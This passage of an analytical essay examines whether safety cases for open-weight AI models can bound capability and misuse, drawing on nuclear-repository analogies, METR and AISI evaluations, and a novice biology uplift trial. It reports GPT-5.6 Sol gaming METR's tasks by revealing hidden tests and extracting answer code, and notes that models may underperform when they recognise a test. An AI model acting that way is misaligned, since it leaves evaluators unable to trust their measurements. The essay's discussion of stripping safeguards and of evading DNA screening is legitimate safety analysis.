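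A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this, because the eighth developer would have to stop however small its own contribution was. It would work only if all the developers used the same limit, including those that had not yet reached it.

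## Why an upper bound on AI capability may not last

A shared limit on absolute risk would work only if a model that met it at release continued to meet it. The published weights don't change, but *C*, the best score any attacker could get from the model, also depends on attackers' tools, skill and the other models they can use, all of which improve.

A simple formula shows what the developer would need to know. Suppose testers get a score of *c* from a model that would be dangerous at *H*. Call the capability that they failed to bring out *u*, and the number of points that better methods add each month *g*. If the gains are steady, the model reaches the dangerous score after

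(*H* − *c* − *u*)/*g*

months. If *H* is 80, *c* is 50, *u* is 10 and *g* is 2, that takes 10 months. Critics of inability arguments doubt that developers know any of these quantities well enough.

### How much a test can miss

The missing amount, *u*, can be large even for a model that seems to lack the dangerous knowledge. Some developers try to make a model forget such knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research that defeated the best of these methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The knowledge was still in the model, and an ordinary test would have missed it. The framework also cites evidence that the gap between dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards is wider in larger models. An allowance for *u* that was generous for a small model may therefore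 be too small for a larger one.

The amount also varies with the subject. OpenAI's further training of gpt-oss-120b, for example, brought out much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

A model can do far better on its best attempt than its average score suggests. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

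An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, and ten trials are too few to show how rare success is. One success in ten trials is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent.

The test was easier than many real attacks. Nobody was defending the network, the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a path through the network. The result may therefore overstate what a better-equipped attacker could do to a well-defended company, but it may also understate what that attacker could get from Kimi K3. Unless we know which error is larger, we can't call the result conservative.

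A model may also do worse than it could when it recognises a test.

### When the tests run out

An inability argument needs a test that the model fails. If the model passes nearly everything, or finds a way around the test, the developer has no reliable value for *c*.

METR had this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

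| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and none of them can serve as an upper bound. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. But finding flaws in a test environment is itself a kind of hacking, so someone worried about cyberattacks might want to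 count it.

The same runs give GPT-5.6 Sol a result of either 11.3 or 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The lower result makes GPT-5.6 Sol an ordinary leading model, and the higher one makes it a model that METR's tasks can't measure.

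METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its conclusion is a reasonable best estimate, but a trend can't rule out a model that departs from it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such a departure in April 2026, when the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that the institute had seen since testing began in 2023.

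Testers can write harder tasks, but a task that takes an expert several weeks takes at least as long to try out on people. Meanwhile, a developer can treat the model as dangerous as a precaution, but it can't use the test to argue that the model is incapable.

### What other people add after release

Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions trained specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that models are easy to modify and that some people want to do so for harmful purposes. It is weaker evidence about *g*, because removing a refusal only exposes an ability that the model already had.

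A comparison published by Moonshot suggests how much further training might add to a model's capability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent, so the filtered model failed twice as often. Further training on the removed data might recover some or all of the 9.5 points, and an attacker with data Moonshot never had might go further. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

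It is uncertain whether attackers could recover the points. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers had tried to fix after training. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. They regard it as an open question whether it works for dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and give the model the missing information through a search tool or documents while it works. Even with filtering, K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor on Moonshot's test.

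Better tools could help a model without any change to its weights. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the same simulated network attack and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. If planning was the weakness, better software around the model could later get it further. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

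These gains matter only while attackers would still choose the old model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published about eight months later, scores 151.6. An attacker could gain about 11 points by switching to Kimi K2.6, without any fine-tuning.

But not everyone can run the newest models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed set-up for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one chip scores 23 points below the top of Mozilla's comparison. Improvements to small, older models could therefore matter for years to an attacker with little money.

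### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers also defend a release by comparing the model with others, and these comparisons quickly become outdated. In August 2025, OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss-120b partly by comparing it with o3. Less than six months later, in January 2026, Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 with open weights. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index and o3 scores 147.3, a difference well within the margin of error. People could then download a model about as capable as o3 in general, without having to fine-tune anything. The index doesn't measure skill with biological weapons.

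Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI uses its index, and AISI matches the best open models with closed ones that perform about as well on its cybersecurity tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

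| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general ability over many tests | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | METR's time horizons | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | general ability, on a different index | November 2026 | 64 days |

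The 64-day figure is the lowest partly because Raschka measured it on the day Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, and by December 3 it had reached 93 days. For other prominent releases, the lag on release day ranged from 71 to 175 days.

The estimates agree fairly well that open models are a few months behind closed ones, but they disagree on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that the gap was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at 3 months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Epoch AI's results count against that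 projection, which comes from an organization that campaigns for open models.

The measured gap also depends on the test. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look wider than it is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

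How far open models lag in general ability also doesn't predict when they will gain a particular dangerous skill. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jumps of April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 had partly matched them. It completed the simulated network attack, which only four publicly released models, all closed, had done before. But on 41 tasks that involved attacking the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

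### Why clay is easier to bound

Nagra's analysts could measure how fast iodine moves through samples of Opalinus Clay and expect much the same result 10,000 years later. Estimates of a rock's properties can still be badly wrong, as early estimates of water flow at Yucca Mountain were. But the mountain stayed the same while hydrologists corrected them, so each new measurement could bring the estimates closer to the truth. With an AI model, the best score attackers can get may rise while testers are still measuring it.

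Attackers can also respond to the safety case, whereas publishing Nagra's calculations does not change how much iodine passes through clay. An attacker who reads which training methods and tools the testers tried can start with different ones, or use the same ones with a larger budget.

Testers have one advantage over geologists because they can run thousands of identical copies of a model. They can measure its current score precisely, but that score doesn't account for methods nobody has invented yet.

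People threaten repositories too, by drilling into them, but few would have a reason to drill at a site without valuable resources. Nagra's analysts could also assume present-day diets, but an AI developer can't assume present-day attack methods, because better methods are one of the main dangers the bound is supposed to cover.

### Wide margins, expiry dates and repeated tests

Defenders of inability arguments can accept much of this and reply that a bound doesn't have to last forever. A developer can leave a wide margin, set an expiry date for the safety case and retest the model before then.

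A wider margin does give more time. In the example at the start of this section, a developer that released only models scoring 30 or less, instead of 50, would double the time to danger from 10 months to 20. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. It leaves the size of the difference to an overall judgement of who could misuse the model, where people would run it, what it can do and how well society could cope.

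It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon changed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how cheating was counted, so a smaller margin would not have covered even the uncertainty from scoring. Nagra's margin came largely from the rock, whereas an AI developer widens its margin by withholding more capable models, including many that would have done no harm, while competitors may publish theirs anyway.

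Repeated tests are most valuable for a hosted model because the developer can restrict it if a new test shows that it has become dangerous. Copies of an open-weight model keep working after its safety case expires. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that if a published model turns out to cross one of their red lines, only measures elsewhere in society can reduce the risk.

It is also harder to know when to repeat the tests. Concordia AI and Z.AI want developers to test again whenever they change the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. But after publication, the important changes are the ones other people make, and the developer may never hear of them. The two organisations suggest monitoring modified versions on public websites and patterns of misuse on similar hosted models, which would reveal some of these changes but not what people do in private.

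A later test can still warn defenders and influence the decision about the next model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when organisations can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before open models with similar abilities arrive. If they do, *H*, the score at which a model becomes dangerous, rises, and a model that would have been dangerous last year may no longer be dangerous. This works better for software, which people can patch, than for harms that are harder to defend against.

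Repeated tests are most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights. Repository operators have a similar period before they seal the tunnels. Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot planned a much shorter period for Kimi K3, launching the model on July 16, 2026 and intending to publish the weights by July 27. For their preliminary assessment, released on July 23, UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. They updated the assessment on August 12. If Moonshot kept to its plan, the update came too late for any dangerous finding to stop publication.

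## Bounding misuse when capability cannot be bounded

A developer that can't say how capable its published model will become can still try to bound the harm people do with it. It can estimate that harm directly, using an upper value for every part of the estimate. Or it can assume that the model is already dangerous and check whether other defences would hold, much as Nagra assumed that canisters failed after 100 years.

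### A model of misuse

The simplest misuse risk model is a multiplication. The harm that an AI model adds in a year is

*N* × *p* × (*r* − 1) × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts (attackers times attempts each), *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, *r* is how many times likelier success becomes with it, and *H* is the harm from one success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success and a loss of 1 million dollars if it works. A model that makes success 1.5 times as likely adds ten successes and 10 million dollars a year.

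Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covering attacks that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They divided each attack into steps and multiplied the chances of success, each conditional on the step before. They first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from reports of past incidents, and then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly hard hacking tasks. They drew values at random from the resulting ranges, as analysts do in a probabilistic performance assessment, to get a distribution of yearly losses in dollars.

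Others have tried the same for biology. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score meant to resemble the expected casualties per incident, and divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) contains a risk model for a hosted assistant that converts the time people need to bypass its safeguards into a yearly risk. This would be of little help to someone publishing weights, because once anyone has shared a version without safeguards, bypassing them takes almost no time and the calculated risk is that of the unprotected AI model.

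### Which factors have an upper value

A bounding calculation needs a defensible upper value for every factor, and only one of them has a ceiling in all cases.

| Factor | Is there a ceiling? | Evidence for an upper value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Only in some scenarios, such as espionage that few states could carry out | Sparse, because attackers don't publish their plans |
| Attempts per attacker | No fixed one, though money, equipment and the risk of arrest limit it | Sparse, because many failed attempts go unreported |
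| Chance of success | 100 percent | Trials and tests of single steps can measure it |
| Harm per success | None that is low enough to be useful | Victims often hide losses, and ransom payments vary widely from year to year |

Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. The nine showed the same pattern, differing far more about numbers of attackers and sizes of losses than about probabilities. The gap widened as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

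For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model to simulate the experts. On ransomware, the one scenario with both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human estimates of the total increase in risk were in some cases more than ten times as high. The simulated estimates also had AI reducing the risk in two scenarios, which the team attributed partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty. An upper bound would have to use the human figures, and nine people's opinions are a weak basis for one. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that other experts could say where they disagree.

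A developer can avoid estimating the least-known factors by making a claim about relative risk. If a model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm from each success, *N* and *H* cancel out, and the risk with the model is *r* times the risk without it. The developer could then claim that a release multiplies the risk by at most some figure, without knowing how many attackers there are. But Murray and colleagues' results count against this condition, because they found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk and none dominated across the scenarios. If a model doubled both the chance of success and the number of attempts, the risk would rise fourfold.

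### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about *r*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants received no instructions beyond safety training and the goal of each task. A random 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

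Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The people with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

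Nine successes are too few to say much about the core sequence. Its completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95 percent range runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two ranges have the same upper end by coincidence.)

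The best estimate of AI's effect on novices in 2025 is a ratio of 1.42, but a developer who wants to claim that AI adds *no more than* a certain amount needs to use 2.62, because the data are compatible with an effect that large. The lack of a significant difference doesn't justify a lower figure, since it means only that the data are also compatible with no effect. If 6.6 in every 100 novices succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.42 adds about 3 successes and a ratio of 2.62 adds about 11. If the true ratio were 2.62, using the best estimate would understate the added risk almost fourfold.

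The gap between the two figures is large because the trial had little statistical power. The designers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the much lower rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted rates of 12 and 27 percent. Both predictions were far too high, but the trial's results don't rule out the ratio between them, 2.25.

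Even 2.62 is not a strict bound. The statistical model leaves a 2.5 percent chance that the ratio is higher, so in Nagra's vocabulary the figure is pessimistic but not conservative. It applies to novices who had four hours of training in using AI and eight weeks in the laboratory. People with more practice or time might gain more from AI. But the work was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

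### Why the trial is already out of date

The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. By January 2026, a month before Hong and colleagues published their results, anyone could download a model with about the same general capability as o3. An upper value measured with the participants' models doesn't cover stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

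Test scores can't be used to update it. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI published the weights of its first open model, Beam. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent, compared with a reference score of 31 percent for human experts, and Beam scored highest. But o3 was already beating experts on several biology tests in 2025, and novices who used it and its rivals completed the core sequence no more often than novices who didn't. A higher score therefore doesn't show whether *r* has risen, or by how much.

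The effect also seems to depend on the kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices worked for up to 13 hours on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Those with AI improved substantially and beat expert baselines on several tests. AI may therefore already help a great deal with planning but much less at the laboratory bench.

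This difference makes it possible to bound the chance that the whole attack succeeds. An attacker who has to complete every stage can't be more likely to succeed than they are at the hardest one. If at most 17 in 100 novices could do the laboratory work (6.6 × 2.62), then at most 17 in 100 could carry out the attack, however much AI helped them with research and planning. The argument resembles the limit on contaminated well water, which held for any flow. It fails if attackers can avoid the hard stage, for example by recruiting an experienced biologist or using equipment that automates the work.

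A developer could keep the figure current by repeating the trial for each new model, but open models now trail closed ones by a few months, and the trial took eight weeks, not counting analysis. Reflection AI ran a quicker version before releasing Beam. A small number of novices, helped by either Beam or Kimi K3, planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, but did no laboratory work. Such a trial can compare how much two models help with planning, but it can't provide an upper bound for the stage that limits success.

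### Assuming the worst classification

OpenAI has taken the other approach with several hosted models. Its rules call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches the "High" level. Wallace and colleagues mention that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model released in July 2025 that can use a browser and other tools, as High in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, taken without proof that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In August 2026 it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity, and in September it classified the model as Critical.

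In an inability argument, the developer has to show that a model lacks a capability, which tests can't do reliably. Here it assumes that the model has the capability and has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Nagra did something similar when it avoided a scientific dispute about fuel dissolution by assuming the less favourable answer. Like Nagra's assumption, the developer's can err only on the safe side, provided that the assumed capability level is high enough. Assuming High gives no protection if the model is really Critical.

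Assuming the worst classification also helps only if there are safeguards to rely on. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, weeks after it had treated ChatGPT agent as High. It could not make the same precautionary assumption about a model it could not restrict after release, so it had to argue that the model was below High. For a developer that publishes weights, assuming the worst classification will often mean not publishing them.

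### Which safeguards survive release

Developers of closed models usually combine several safeguards. The table shows what happens to them when the weights are public.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone finds a way round it | A little further training removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Users can switch them off |
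| Customer checks and monitoring | The developer can close accounts | Only companies that host the model can do this |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Stays in effect | Stays in effect, but attackers can supply what is missing |
| Training that resists tampering | Matters if customers can fine-tune the model | Makes it more expensive to remove other safeguards |

Filtering the training data is the strongest remaining safeguard. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a user can't reactivate what a model never learned, and recent studies found that filtering didn't make models worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

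Filtering training data has had mixed results in practice. By Moonshot's own test, filtering removed only part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill. It made no noticeable difference to gpt-oss-120b's performance on biology tests. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content from Beam's training data, and says it will filter for individual harms in future models. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long and expensive training run. They also think a model might work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents.

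Tamper resistance is less developed. Researchers want removing a safeguard to cost about as much as training the model again, but a few steps of further training can often undo current safeguards. Attackers don't need to collect harmful examples for this training, because they can prompt some models to write them. According to the framework, the tests used to judge these defences can also make them look more durable than they are. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so developers can only make removal more expensive. If tamper resistance had fully succeeded for gpt-oss-120b, removing its safeguards would have required about 4 million dollars of computing time and the expertise to train such a model. OpenAI assumed that its attacker could not train one from scratch.

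Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous capabilities to separate parts of a model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release. If this worked, it would be closer to a real barrier than anything that relies on making misuse difficult or expensive, but so far they have demonstrated it only in small models.

### Whether the safeguards fail together

As with a repository's barriers, several safeguards protect a hosted model much better than a single safeguard does only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose four safeguards each stop 90 percent of harmful requests. If they are independent, one request in 10,000 gets through. But a request disguised as ordinary research may get past the model, the filter on requests and the filter on answers, because all three assess much the same text. If a disguise gets past these three, only the fourth safeguard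 is left, and one in ten requests that use the disguise gets through.

When a model's weights are published, the first three safeguards in the table fail together, because anyone who downloads the model controls all of them. The other two could also fail together, because a well-funded team with its own dangerous data could train the missing knowledge into the model and break its resistance to tampering in the process.

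The number of copies makes misuse harder to bound. When one defective canister in a repository leaks, the others stay sealed, but a team that removes the safeguards from one copy of a model can publish the result, and everyone else can then use it without any skill. Flaws also spread without an attacker, because many products rely on a few open models, and a model's developer can't make the product makers install a correction.

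Defences outside the model are more independent. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus, and retraining a model can't disable that check. But a model may help people get past it. Reflection AI tested whether open models could disguise dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them, while keeping the originals recoverable. Beam scored 28 percent on average and 52 percent counting only the best of three attempts at each sequence, while Kimi K3 averaged 46 percent. The test had only ten sequences, other AI models graded the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA, so it is unclear whether real suppliers would be deceived. Still, the results show that a single model could both help someone plan an attack and weaken one of the main outside defences against it.

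### A what-if case for an AI model

For a hosted model, testers could copy the barrier removal studies for Yucca Mountain by switching off safeguards one at a time and in combination, then counting how many harmful requests succeed. They would have an advantage over the repository analysts, who could remove a barrier only in a calculation.

People routinely remove the refusals from open-weight models, so a developer should treat removal as the expected course of events, not as a what-if case. For a what-if case, the developer would have to go beyond the evidence and assume, for example, that the model turns every novice into a competent laboratory worker. The chance of success can't exceed 100 percent, so the model would add about 93 successes per 100 attempts at the laboratory trial's tasks, compared with 11 at the trial's upper value. If the harm calculated from that upper value were less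 than one-ninth of an acceptable level, the developer would not need to know how capable the model was.

This margin covers only the laboratory stage. If AI also made it much easier to obtain materials and use the weapon, the total could rise by far more than nine times. More people might also try if success were nearly certain, and *N* is one of the factors without a defensible upper value. No regulator has set an acceptable level of expected harm to compare the result with. Reflection AI rates Beam's risk in biology as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially worsen the threat relative to comparable open models. The rating doesn't cover how much harm Beam and those models could do together.

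A developer would still learn from the exercise which outside defences it was relying on. Before publishing the weights, a developer relying on DNA screening could give the suppliers time to test their software against the model.
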